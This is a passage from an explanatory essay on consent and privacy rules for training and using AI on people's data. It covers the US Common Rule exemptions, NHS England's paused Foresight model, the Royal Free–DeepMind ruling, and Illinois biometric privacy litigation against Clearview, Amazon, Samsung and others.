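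Two exemptions depend on broad consent. Under section 46.104(d)(7), an institution may store material for later research after a limited review of the consent. Under section 46.104(d)(8), a researcher may use the material if an IRB confirms that the project falls within the consent and protects privacy. One experienced reviewer can confirm this alone. The researcher must not plan to return individual results unless the law requires it, so an American donor could be in much the same position as Ilona in Hungary.

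The 2017 rule also added a notice, in section 46.116(b)(9). When a study collects identifiable information or samples, the consent form must state whether researchers might later remove the identifiers and reuse the material without asking again. A volunteer who objects can decline to join. But only people given a research consent form see this notice, and most hospital records come from ordinary treatment.

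The departments required themselves to re-examine what "identifiable" means within a year and then at least every four years. They must also consider which technologies can make anonymous material identifiable, and publish a list of them.

### Why institutions rarely use broad consent

About a year after the revised rule took effect, BRANY, an organisation that runs IRBs, observed that institutions did not seem to be using the new broad consent option. BRANY's *Challenges and questions remain as the one year anniversary of the implementation* explains that the need for broad consent shrank once the departments let researchers go on using samples without names. Some universities have openly declined the option. Columbia University's *The Revised Common Rule* states that the university has no plans to review studies under the two exemptions, and *Exempt Research Categories* shows the same policy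 at the University of North Texas. At California State University, Monterey Bay, the research committee, CPHS, calls tracking each person's wishes "excessively burdensome" in *Implementation EXCEPTION to the Revised Common Rule*.

The tracking is hard because an IRB cannot later waive consent for someone who has declined to give it, as *Understanding Broad Consent* explains. A hospital that asks 10,000 patients must therefore record every refusal and ensure that each department respects it. BRANY asks what happens when a patient gives different answers at two clinics. The rule does not define a refusal, according to Bloomberg Law's *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule*, so it is unclear whether a patient who never answers has refused.

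A hospital can avoid all this by removing names or applying for a waiver instead of asking for consent. COGR's *Summary of Changes to the Common Rule* notes that both routes stayed open after the revision. Three universities' policies and one organisation's impression are thin evidence of national practice, but few hospitals are likely to have volunteered for the extra work.

### A hospital trains a model on old scans

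Suppose an American hospital has a federal grant to train a model that spots early lung cancer in chest scans. The hospital holds scans and follow-up records for 200,000 patients. One of them is Ruth, who had a chest scan in 2014 after a fall.

The hospital must first decide whether the project is research. Its staff might argue that they are only improving their own service. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the head of HHS, addressed this argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). SACHRP accepts the argument if developers will apply the algorithm only to the original dataset. If they intend to use it on a wider community or on future data, SACHRP sees little difference from developing a laboratory test and thinks the same degree of oversight should apply. The lung model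 is for future patients, so on this view it is research. SACHRP only advises, however, and a hospital may see its own project differently.

The next question is whether Ruth is a human subject. If she has died, she is not, because the Common Rule covers only living people. A lung cancer model may learn a good deal from people who died of the disease, and the rule does not protect them. If she is alive, the answer depends on what the researchers receive. If the hospital's data office replaces her name with a code and keeps the key, the researchers cannot readily tell who she is, and the rule does not apply to their work.

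SACHRP also considered whether a developer could argue that photographs from the web, like Marta's, are not "about" the people in them if nobody wants to learn anything about those people. It rejected this reading because the wording was never meant that way.

If the researchers do see Ruth's name, the project may still be exempt under section 46.104(d)(4), which allows researchers to reuse identifiable records without consent in several situations. One is when the records are publicly available. Hospital scans are not, but social media posts often count as public, even if people wrote them for friends. Another is when the researchers write down what they need without names, do not contact the patients and do not try to identify them again.

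The most important exemption for hospitals involves HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, whose privacy rule governs health records held by hospitals, insurers and others. The Common Rule exempts research on identifiable records when HIPAA already regulates the researchers' use of them, which the Congressional Research Service says was meant to avoid regulating the same work twice. Under HIPAA, the hospital generally needs Ruth's authorisation to use her identifiable record for research, but an IRB or a similar privacy board can waive this requirement, and she may never hear of the decision.

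Some projects pass through none of these exits. If the hospital sends scans with names to a university team that HIPAA does not cover, and the team keeps the names, the team needs an IRB. The IRB can still waive consent under section 46.116(f) if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk
- the team could not practicably do it without the waiver
- the team could not practicably do it without identifiable records
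- the waiver will not harm the patients' rights and welfare
- patients will get further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate

SACHRP thinks it very likely that AI research would qualify. The IRB would probably find the risk minimal, because the rule compares it with the risks of daily life, and companies and public bodies now collect data about people all the time. This standard is uncomfortable for privacy, because the more data others gather about Ruth, the easier it is to show that one more use adds little risk.

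If the hospital had once asked Ruth for broad consent and she had refused, the IRB could not waive consent for her identifiable record. But this bar covers only identifiable material, so the data office could still remove her name and add her scan to the collection.

### What a record without a name can reveal

Each of these steps relies on the idea that a record without a name is anonymous. SACHRP doubts this because researchers can combine datasets, and a few ordinary details may then identify someone. If Ruth's record gives her age, her injuries and the date of her fall, anyone who finds a local news report of the accident may be able to name her. SACHRP adds that patients had no real choice about supplying the information, since they cannot get treatment without a record.

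Another risk, besides someone identifying Ruth, is that a model can infer things people never disclosed. SACHRP calls such inference one of the goals of AI research, and asks whether researchers could in effect create "virtual subjects", whose private lives they study without the duties they would owe to people they can name. Some techniques protect anonymity much better, but they are complex and often make the data less useful. SACHRP expects few researchers to use them unless regulators insist.

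In 2022 SACHRP said the promised re-examination of identifiability was overdue. It concluded that much AI research complies with the rules but may not adequately protect people.

### The finished tool reads a new patient's scan

The hospital now has a working model and wants to try it on Sam, who comes in with a cough. At first it may run the model silently, comparing its scores with the radiologists' findings without anyone acting on the scores, so Sam's care doesn't change. His scan is then another record, and the researchers can use the same routes they used for Ruth's. SACHRP sees no clear difference in protection between people whose data train a model and people whose data test it.

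The requirements change if the hospital runs a clinical trial that assigns some patients to doctors who see the model's score and others to doctors who do not, because the researchers are then intervening in Sam's care. They need his consent unless an IRB grants a waiver, which would be hard to justify for a tool that could delay a cancer diagnosis. The consent form must begin with the key reasons for and against joining. It must say that the study is research, which procedures are experimental, and what the foreseeable risks are, such as a missed tumour or a needless biopsy. It must also tell Sam what other care is available and that he can refuse or leave without penalty.

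The form must also include the notice about reuse, which may tell Sam that researchers could remove his name and use his scan in later studies, including one that trains another model. SACHRP thinks this notice is misleading on its own because it suggests that removing a name is enough to protect privacy. It wants forms to warn people that someone might still connect sensitive information to them. Sam's trial may also fall under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA proposed in 2022 to bring its rules for human research closer to the Common Rule but has not finished doing so, according to the Congressional Research Service.

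A year later the trial has ended and the hospital uses the model routinely. Sam returns with another cough, the model analyses his scan and his doctor recommends a biopsy. The Common Rule no longer applies, because the hospital is treating him, not studying him. No IRB reviews this use of the model, and no federal research consent form mentions it. HIPAA lets the hospital use his record for treatment without his authorisation.

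Consent to treatment comes from state law instead. Sam must agree to the biopsy, and his doctor has to explain its risks and alternatives. Some states require the doctor to disclose what a competent doctor normally would, and others what a reasonable patient would want to know. Neither test automatically requires the doctor to mention the software behind a recommendation. A few states have specific rules on this. Texas, for example, requires some disclosure of AI in health care.

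Hospitals have sensible reasons not to ask for separate consent to every tool. Doctors have long used laboratory machines and risk calculators without mentioning them, and a longer form would not necessarily leave Sam better informed. But if the model's score is the main reason for the biopsy, Sam can hardly weigh the advice without knowing about the score. He might ask how often the model is wrong for people his age, or whether a radiologist has looked at the scan independently. If nobody tells him, the hospital may have only what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent. A short explanation during the conversation about the biopsy would probably help him more than a clause in the admission papers.

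His new scan also goes into his record, where researchers may find it when they train the next version.

### Harms that IRBs leave out

Suppose the hospital's poorer patients used to get fewer follow-up scans, so doctors missed some of their cancers. The records then understate how much cancer they had. A model trained on these records may learn to score such patients as low risk, and doctors who trust it will go on missing tumours. This harm leaves Ruth's privacy intact, and the people who suffer it may not be in the training data.

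An IRB could ask whether the selection of subjects is equitable, as the rule requires. But under section 46.111(a)(2), IRBs should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". SACHRP expects most IRBs to read this as excluding harms to groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. They must still consider the importance of the knowledge that the research may produce. An IRB would therefore weigh the lives that the lung model could save across the country without weighing the diagnoses it could delay among poorer patients.

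The restriction has a reasonable purpose. A hospital committee is poorly placed to predict how society will use a discovery, and if it tried, it might block useful research on subjects its members found politically awkward. SACHRP doubts that institutions can handle the problem alone, because each would set its own standard and some communities would be better protected than others. It recommends that HHS consult affected groups, then issue guidance on weighing the likely benefits and harms to them when HHS decides which AI projects to fund.

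Tribes are a partial exception. The Common Rule does not override tribal laws that give research subjects more protection, and SACHRP cites the Havasupai as evidence that a group can have its own view of the value of research. Many other groups have equally strong shared concerns but no government to negotiate for them.

### The case for the exemptions

As with biobanks, the simplest defence of not seeking consent is that nobody could ask everyone. If it took ten minutes to find and speak to each of the 200,000 patients, the calls would add up to more than 33,000 hours, or a year's work for about 17 people.

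Asking for consent could also make the model worse for the people who most need a good one. Suppose 20,000 of the patients belong to a minority, and half of them agree to take part, compared with 80 percent of everyone else. The minority's share of the data would fall from 10 percent to about 6.5 percent. This invented example shows how asking for consent can itself cause the kind of group harm that worries SACHRP.

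Defenders add that the risk to each patient is small. A researcher who studies 200,000 scans has no interest in Ruth, and careful storage should make a leak unlikely. SACHRP accepts part of this case. It describes exemptions as attempts to balance new knowledge against people's control over their data, and says the current approach "is not necessarily wrong", although regulators designed it before large-scale AI research was common.

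These arguments justify not telephoning everybody, but they do not show that patients should be told nothing. A hospital could post a notice about the project on its website and in its waiting rooms, and remove anyone who objected. That would take far less than 17 years of staff time. Some people would never see the notice, as with other opt-out schemes, but Ruth would at least have a chance to object.

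### The position in 2026

A Congressional Research Service briefing from April 2026 still described the 2017 text as the law. The rule still does not cover research on records and samples without identifiers, or on genome sequences with no name attached. The briefing lists, as a question for policymakers, whether the protections are sufficient when researchers use identifiable records to develop AI. It also mentions critics who say AI is making it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous material. It describes the duty to re-examine identifiability but reports no result.

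HHS has been moving towards less regulation. According to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, it is considering a revision of the Common Rule that would expand the exemptions for some low-risk research and make small changes to approved studies easier. The 2017 revision had already ended annual reviews of certain low-risk studies. Tsan, a researcher who evaluated its effects, told the journalist Kusterbeck that this saves time, but that nothing in the revision was designed to better protect subjects. That judgement seems a little harsh, given the revision's new notice about reuse.

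*Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter post hostile to the plan, quotes the government's argument that the framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". SACHRP had said something similar about AI, but wanted better protection. HHS also wants to clarify what counts as undue influence on a person deciding whether to take part. In October, a Hebrew article on the planned changes (Blizovsky, 2026) reported that HHS wants rules better suited to health systems that mix research and quality improvement with everyday care. HHS acknowledges that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the rules differently.

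HHS has also finalised changes to HIPAA's privacy rule, Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reported in November. The changes HHS had planned mainly concerned patients' access to their own records and how information is shared to coordinate care, according to Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates*. They would help Ruth get a copy of her scan, but not find out whether anyone had trained a model on it.

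The Common Rule revision was still a plan in early October, and HHS had not published the wording of the new exemptions, so hospitals that train models on old records could not yet tell whether they would face fewer checks.

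## Foresight, an AI model trained on the health records of 57 million people

The researchers who trained Foresight used records without names, as the American hospital did with Ruth's scans. The dispute in England was mainly about what the records were used for. The health service had collected some of them for research on Covid-19, and family doctors doubted that permission for that research covered an AI model that could predict almost any illness.

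### A model that continues medical histories

Researchers at University College London and King's College London built Foresight and trained it on the health records of about 57 million people, roughly the whole population of England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares the model to autocomplete. Foresight learns to predict the next event in a medical history, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word in a text.

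The researchers turned each patient's history into a sequence of codes, using about 40,000 possible codes for events such as diagnoses, operations and prescriptions. One sequence might contain a woman's age, then high blood pressure, a prescription and a hospital admission. During training, the program compared the model's prediction of each next code with the actual code and adjusted the parameters, much as it did for the face matcher. The trained model can extend a patient's history into the future one event at a time. Running it repeatedly from the same starting point gives many possible futures. If 80 out of 1,000 include a heart attack, the estimated risk is 8 percent.

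According to *Foresight* (Ellershaw, 2025), a set of slides by one of the researchers, the national Foresight model copies the architecture of Meta's Llama network, but its 243 million parameters started at random values. The Observer's *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) was therefore only partly right to describe it as using Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. The confusion may come from Foresight 2, a separate model described in *Large Language Models for Medical Forecasting* (2024). Its developers started with two ready-made models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and trained them further on a collection of hospital records called MIMIC-III. The difference matters for consent because a model that began with Meta's parameters would already have contained some medical information from the web, whereas the national Foresight learned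 everything from patients' records.

NHS England says the training records contain more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023. Ellershaw's slides give about 8 billion, and *Foresight-SDE* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues), a poster from the same team, gives 13 billion events from 51 million patients. The figures may describe different stages of the work. The lowest is equivalent to about 140 events per person.

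The training took four days on eight graphics processors inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computing platform where approved researchers can analyse records but cannot take them away. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power. NHS England says neither company could see the data, the model or its results.

The researchers planned to test Foresight's predictions of about 1,500 diseases, in the 30 days after a Covid infection and over all of 2023. They hoped later versions would help hospitals forecast demand and doctors find patients at high risk, but no doctor has used Foresight to treat anyone.

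### Records collected for the pandemic

Family doctors in England, known as GPs, hold the fullest record of most people's health. Each practice is the legal controller of its records, which means it decides how others may use them (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). In 2020 the health service began collecting coded GP histories from across the country for Covid-19 purposes only. Nobody asked patients for consent, but the dataset left out those who had already registered an objection with their practice.

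Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research charity, led a group of universities that obtained these and other records to study heart disease and Covid-19. One agreement with the health service covered the whole programme, and the programme's own board approved individual projects. The privacy group medConfidential says Foresight became one of these projects in 2023.

GPs' leaders learned of the project only when its organisers publicised it in May 2025. On 29 May the Joint GP IT Committee, which represents the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The committee wrote that it had "serious concerns about the lawfulness of the data use", according to HSJ's *Major AI project paused over patient data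 concerns* (2025). Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, said that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data "beyond what they've given permission for" (RCGP, 2025). Strictly, patients had given no permission, because the government collected the records under its pandemic powers. But those powers came with a promise about how the data would be used, and GPs had handed over the records on that basis.

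Whether Foresight kept the promise depends on what "Covid-19 research" means. The researchers could say that the pandemic affected nearly every disease, because hospitals postponed operations and people stayed away from their doctors. A model of those indirect effects has to cover far more than infections. But Ellershaw's slides list three aims for the project: to show that the NHS can train AI models on national data, to predict the direct and indirect outcomes of Covid-19, and to stimulate debate about how the NHS should use such data. Only the second was about the pandemic. The rules could limit the questions that researchers put to the model, but its parameters would still hold what it had learned about heart disease or cancer.

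Whether Foresight counted as pandemic research also matters for patients who had used England's National Data Opt-Out, which is meant to stop their confidential information being used beyond their own care. NHS England did not apply the opt-out to pandemic research. medConfidential accepts that exception for real pandemic work, but argues that it gave NHS England no reason to include these patients if Foresight was something else.

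### How NHS England and the researchers defend the project

NHS England agreed to pause the project while its own data protection officer reviewed it, but did not concede that anything had gone wrong. The pause became public in early June 2025. In Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), a spokesperson said that the agreement with the universities had gone through the GPs' own advisory group. The records carried no names, and only approved researchers could work on them. Staff would check that each result could not identify a patient before it left the secure environment, and the model itself could not leave.

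According to *NHS: Databases* (Merron, 2025), a health minister's written answer to the House of Lords, an independent group reviewed the agreement eight times between June 2020 and November 2022, and the GPs' advisory group gave advice in 2020 and 2021. Each project also needed separate approvals from the programme's board and from the health service's representative on it. Members of the public helped review Foresight, according to King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025).

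The researchers had a strong reason for wanting everyone's records. Chris Tomlinson, who co-led the research, argued in the same announcement that a model can serve all patients only if it is trained on records from all kinds of patients, including minorities and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out. If a condition affects one person in 100,000, a collection of 1.5 million records, the size used for an earlier version of Foresight at a London hospital, would include about 15 people with it, while the national collection would include about 570. Asking for consent would also have excluded some groups more than others, as in the example of the lung scans.

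The researchers also said publicly that the model was "currently restricted to COVID-related research" and that they were exploring how to widen its scope. medConfidential complains that the original publicity barely mentioned the restriction and that the organisers edited their pages after the row. The current version of King's College London's announcement mentions the restriction twice.

The minister's defence is stronger on security than on whether the data was used for its approved purpose. If Foresight began in 2023, all the reviews the minister cited came before it, so the reviewers approved a programme on heart disease and Covid-19 without seeing a plan to train a general predictive model. The health service's representative on the board may have seen the plan, but the GPs' advisers apparently did not.

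### The complaint to the regulator

medConfidential sent the ICO its own complaint on 6 July 2025, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*. Its main argument was that a Covid-only permission from 2020 could not justify training a general model from 2023. It had found no sign of Foresight in the minutes of NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data, nor in those of the GPs' group.

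The complaint also disputed the claim that personal information had been "stripped away". NHS England had replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code, but each patient's events remained linked. As with the date of Ruth's fall, someone who knew a few details could find a patient's whole history. The dates on which a woman gave birth to three children, for example, are probably unique to her. The secure environment makes such a search hard, but under the ICO's guidance such coded data is personal data, so data protection law applies.

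medConfidential added that the researchers had not shown that the model itself was free of patients' data. Foresight has only about four parameters for each person, so it cannot have stored everyone's history, but like the face matcher it may have memorised some unusual ones. Keeping the model locked inside the environment reduces this risk, though it would return if hospitals received copies.

By then NHS England had stopped letting the programme's board approve new projects alone. It sent the projects already waiting for approval to the Advisory Group for Data, which did not support most of them at first. The group never reviewed Foresight, but its response to the other projects suggests that the board had been more permissive than the health service's usual reviewers.

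The ICO has not published its findings, as far as medConfidential can tell. In September 2025 it answered a request (*IC-421499-H9Y4*) for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight but withheld part of the information. The only detailed account of the outcome therefore comes from a complainant, in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* (2026). On this account, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made the decisions about the data. The ICO agreed that NHS England was the controller and HDR UK was not, and medConfidential says the complaint then lost its basis. The ICO also accepted that Foresight was a Covid project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance that it was. If that is right, nobody outside the two organisations tested the claim that Foresight was a Covid project, on which the permission depended.

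### Still paused in 2026

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the model. medConfidential quotes them as saying they had trained several versions and run first tests, but had not asked to take the results out of the secure environment before the pause. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well Foresight predicts, or whether it needed 57 million records. Another line credits a senior HDR UK scientist with having "coordinated approvals for and access to data", which medConfidential takes as proof that HDR UK had made the decisions after all. But someone can coordinate approvals without granting them, so the line is weaker evidence than medConfidential suggests.

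As of medConfidential's latest accounts, NHS England had not lifted the pause. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group says the researchers have not submitted the project for the approval that others now need.

The government decided to let UK Biobank have its volunteers' records from the pandemic dataset. That decision would not have covered Foresight, because almost none of the 57 million people had joined a study like UK Biobank. Ali, a trainee GP, warns about a proposal to move control over patients' records from doctors to politicians. If that happens, GPs may find it harder to stop a similar project.

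### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Nobody claimed that training Foresight was part of treating the people whose records were used. Ten years earlier, a London hospital trust had claimed that a different use of patient records was part of treatment.

English doctors owe their patients a duty of confidence, but a GP who refers a patient to a hospital sends her history without asking her to sign a form. The law treats her as having agreed, because she would expect the people treating her to share what they need. This implied consent covers only "direct care", the care of that particular patient. To use confidential records for anything else, the health service generally needs explicit consent or a legal power that sets the duty aside, as the pandemic rules did.

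In 2015 the Royal Free, a hospital trust in north London, agreed to give Google's AI company DeepMind the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was developing Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors when a blood test suggests a sudden kidney injury. Streams applied a fixed NHS formula, so DeepMind needed the records to test the app, not to train a model. The Royal Free relied on implied consent for direct care. It reasoned that doctors could not safely use the app on patients without first testing it on realistic data.

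Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the health service on confidentiality, thought implied consent could cover Streams once doctors were using it on their patients, but not the transfer of records for testing. In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the deal "failed to comply with data protection law", as The Verge's *Google's DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data* reported. The ICO found that the trust had not told patients enough and that they would not reasonably have expected the transfer. It was also not persuaded that a test needed 1.6 million records. It did not fine the trust, which promised to change its practices, and doctors could keep using the app under a newer agreement.

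Andrew Prismall, a former patient, later sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had sent. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. Someone who sues for a group without asking its members has to show that every member has a case, but the records varied too much, and some contained little more than the fact of a hospital visit. There was therefore no trial on whether the transfer had wronged patients with more sensitive records.

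Suppose Grace went to the Royal Free with a broken wrist in 2013. Sending her record to DeepMind two years later was not part of treating her wrist, and she had no reason to expect it. If she came back in 2017 and Streams warned her doctor about her kidneys, using her blood test would be part of her treatment, so implied consent would cover it. The same distinction applies to Foresight. Training it on Grace's history was not part of her care, but a GP who ran a finished version on that history to decide whether she needed treatment would be caring for her.

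The Royal Free was right that untested software is dangerous, and Grace might have been glad of the test when her kidneys failed. But future patients benefit from testing whether or not their own records were used in it. If that benefit counted as direct care, hospitals could rely on implied consent for almost any medical research.

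## The Illinois biometric privacy act

In the Royal Free case, whether sending the records was lawful depended on whether testing an app counted as treating patients. Illinois has a simpler rule for fingerprints and face scans. Since 2008, companies there have needed a person's written permission before collecting them, whether to train a model or to unlock a door.

### What a company must do

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* in 2008, when companies were testing finger scanners in the state's grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. Legislators worried that people can replace a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. The act therefore protects biometric identifiers, which it defines as fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also protects information that a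 company derives from them and uses to identify someone.

Before collecting biometric data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a signed release, which can be electronic. The company must also publish a policy for destroying the data when it no longer needs them or three years after its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. It generally needs the person's consent to share the data. It may not sell them or otherwise profit from them, even with consent.

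Anyone can sue a company that violates their rights under the act, whereas in Texas only the attorney general can enforce the equivalent law. A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or the person's actual losses if they are higher, plus lawyers' fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a suit over the thumbprint that a Six Flags amusement park took from a 14-year-old boy for his season pass. It held that his family did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

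The act exempts government agencies and their contractors, so the police don't need a release to search for a face. It also exempts hospital patients' data and financial institutions that federal privacy law regulates. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, found in August 2026 that a company supplying voice identification to a financial firm was exempt too.

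The act lets employers make the release a condition of employment, so a new worker who would rather use a punch card may have to sign or look for another job. Her signature would be "effective" consent in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, because it satisfies the rules, but it is doubtful whether she agrees freely.

### The same duty in training and deployment

The duty begins when a company collects or possesses the data for any purpose. If Marta and Daniel both lived in Chicago, the company that trained the face matcher would need a release from her, and the office block would need one from him. The American hospital, by contrast, followed different rules for Ruth's old scans, Sam's trial and Sam's routine care.

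The act excludes photographs, which makes it harder to apply to training. The company could copy Marta's holiday pictures without a release, and its duty would begin only when software measured the face in them. Companies have argued that measurements taken from a photograph should also be excluded. Judges have mostly disagreed, because that reading would exempt nearly all face recognition from the act.

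A developer could still argue that the embeddings its program computes during training are not scans of face geometry, or that they cannot identify anyone. Apple makes similar arguments about "faceprints", the lists of 128 numbers that its Photos app computes from users' pictures. In September 2026 a federal judge left these questions for trial, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026).

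### Photographs from Flickr

In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset for researchers made from about a million photographs in a public set of some 100 million Flickr pictures. Face software made more mistakes on women and on people with darker skin, and IBM hoped a more varied dataset would help developers correct this. IBM's software recorded measurements of each face, such as the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth. The photographers had posted the pictures under licences that let others reuse them, but those licences dealt with the photographers' copyright, and the people in the pictures had often agreed only to be photographed.

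Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois men whose pictures were in the dataset, sued IBM in 2020. They also sued Microsoft, Amazon and other companies that had obtained copies. The companies argued that they had done nothing relevant in Illinois.

Illinois courts assume that a state law does not apply outside Illinois unless the legislature clearly intended it to. Both sides in the Seventh Circuit's *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025) accepted that this applies to the biometric act. A plaintiff must therefore show that the events took place mainly in Illinois. This is easy for a worker who presses her finger on a scanner in Chicago, but much harder for a man who uploads a photograph at home in Illinois if software in another state measures it years later.

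In 2020 and 2021, judges in Chicago and Seattle refused to dismiss the suits against IBM, Microsoft and Amazon on the basis of this defence, because they could not tell without evidence where the companies had acted. In October 2022, once he had the evidence, the Seattle judge, James Robart, ruled for Microsoft and Amazon. Their staff had downloaded and examined the dataset in other states, and he found that the case was not connected closely enough to Illinois just because the men lived there and had uploaded their photos there. The companies said their staff had found the dataset unsuitable and trained nothing on it, so Robart did not decide whether training a model on someone's face without a release breaks the act.

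In April 2021, Robart had already dismissed the two men's claim that Microsoft profited from their faces by using them to improve its products. He read the ban on profiting as applying only to companies that give others access to the data or sell a product that contains it. On that reading, the company that trained on Marta's pictures could sell its matcher without violating the ban, because buyers would get the ability to match faces but not her faceprint.

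The act's wording is the same for training and deployment, but its effect differs because a developer can train a model in any state, while a camera in a Chicago lobby can only scan people there.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, which scraped photographs from social media, fared worse. Its software computes an embedding, or "facial vector", from each photograph. A customer submits a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the websites they came from. The Seventh Circuit warned in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) that a search can reveal someone's relationships, politics and religion as well as her name. The database holds more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review. Clearview has to keep all the vectors because its customers search them.

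The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the Illinois act and settled in 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the act, and had to let Illinois residents opt out. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors.

A separate class action covered almost anybody in the United States whose face was online. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the two sides settled for the value of a 23 percent stake in the company, which was about $51.75 million at a valuation of $225 million. The payment would come due if Clearview went public or was bought, though a court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17 percent of revenue. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one.

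Two members of the class objected that the deal let Clearview continue operating and would pay its victims more as the company grew. A group of states supported them and argued that the deal should at least offer everyone an opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). The Seventh Circuit rejected these objections in July 2026, reasoning that the Illinois act could not support a nationwide order against Clearview, that the other claims were speculative, and that a trial might have bankrupted the company before it paid anyone.

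But the court threw out the settlement because nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would receive one share. It also noted that all eight original class representatives had refused to sign and that the lawyers had replaced them. The case is back with the trial judge, and nobody has received money from the settlement.

### Lipstick and glasses

In 2020, Tanya Svoboda pressed a "try on" button while shopping for lipstick on Amazon's mobile website. Software located her facial features through the phone's camera and added the lipstick to the picture. She sued because Amazon had not given her the written notice or obtained the release that the act requires. In December 2025, the Seventh Circuit let her case proceed on behalf of everyone who had used the feature in Illinois since September 2016, probably more than 100,000 people.

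The judges did not decide whether Amazon had broken the act. They thought users were unlikely to sue individually because the plaintiffs had already spent over $100,000 on experts to examine the software. Users will have to use billing addresses, internet location data or sworn statements to show that they were in Illinois. The court affirmed its decision in March 2026, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026), and Amazon said it would ask the US Supreme Court to review it (Mealey's, *Amazon Pledges To Seek High Court Review Of Class Certification*, 2026).

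Amazon argues that its users consented. The judges observed that all the users had pressed the same button, so a court can decide for all of them at once whether they consented. A user who sees virtual lipstick on her lips understands that software has found her mouth. But the button gave no information about whether Amazon kept the measurements of her face, or for how long, which the act requires companies to explain.

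Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses online, faced a similar suit and argued instead that fitting virtual frames to a customer's face was health care, which the act exempts. An Illinois state court had already rejected the claim that its shop was a health care setting, according to Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*. Gunnar then relied on another part of the exemption, for treatment under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. In July 2026 Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that "[b]etter-appearing glasses are not medical treatment", and the Seventh Circuit sent the case back for further proceedings. The quotation is from *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026), by the plaintiff's lawyers, DiCello Levitt.

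### Faces in a phone's photo album

To sort pictures by person, the Gallery app on Samsung phones looks for faces in each photograph the owner saves, computes a template of each face and groups the ones that match. Owners sued Samsung because it had not asked for permission, and complained that they could not switch the feature off.

FindLaw's *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* reproduces the Seventh Circuit's August 2026 opinion in Samsung's favor. The judges read "possess", "collect", "capture" and "obtain" as requiring some control over the data. They found that the phone owners had not plausibly alleged that the templates ever left their phones or that Samsung could use them. They compared Samsung with the maker of a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a sitter's face, because the maker sells the instrument but the artist keeps the portraits.

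The comparison is fair to Samsung but doesn't help a passerby in the background of a picture. The app computes her template even though she neither bought the phone nor took the picture. If Samsung is not collecting the template, the phone's owner presumably is. The act's definition of a private entity includes individuals, so a judge who read it literally could require the owner to get written releases from everyone in his pictures, which legislators can hardly have intended.

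The protection for manufacturers may not extend to faceprints stored on their own servers. Apple synchronises some faceprints to its servers in encrypted form and says it cannot read them. According to Rijo, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel held that Apple still controls them because it can lock, move or delete them. She left for trial whether Apple controls the faceprints that stay on users' devices. Apple does not dispute that it published no retention policy for them and obtained no written consent.

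### Scanning someone to find out whether she agreed

A phone maker can avoid the problem of getting consent from passersby by leaving the data on the phone. This doesn't work for the owner of an office block, who owns both the camera and the computer that processes the data.

Suppose 500 people who work in a building have signed releases, and its face-matching software stores a point for each of their faces. Nadia, a courier who has signed nothing, walks in. The software can determine that she is not on the list only by turning her face into a point, comparing it with all 500, and finding that every comparison falls below the threshold. By then it has already measured her face. Deleting the measurement a moment later limits the damage but does not replace the permission that the building's operator should have obtained first.

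Keeping a list of people who refuse makes the problem worse, because the system has to store their faces to recognise and exclude them. Clearview's opt-out worked similarly, requiring Illinois residents to upload a photograph so that the company could block their results.
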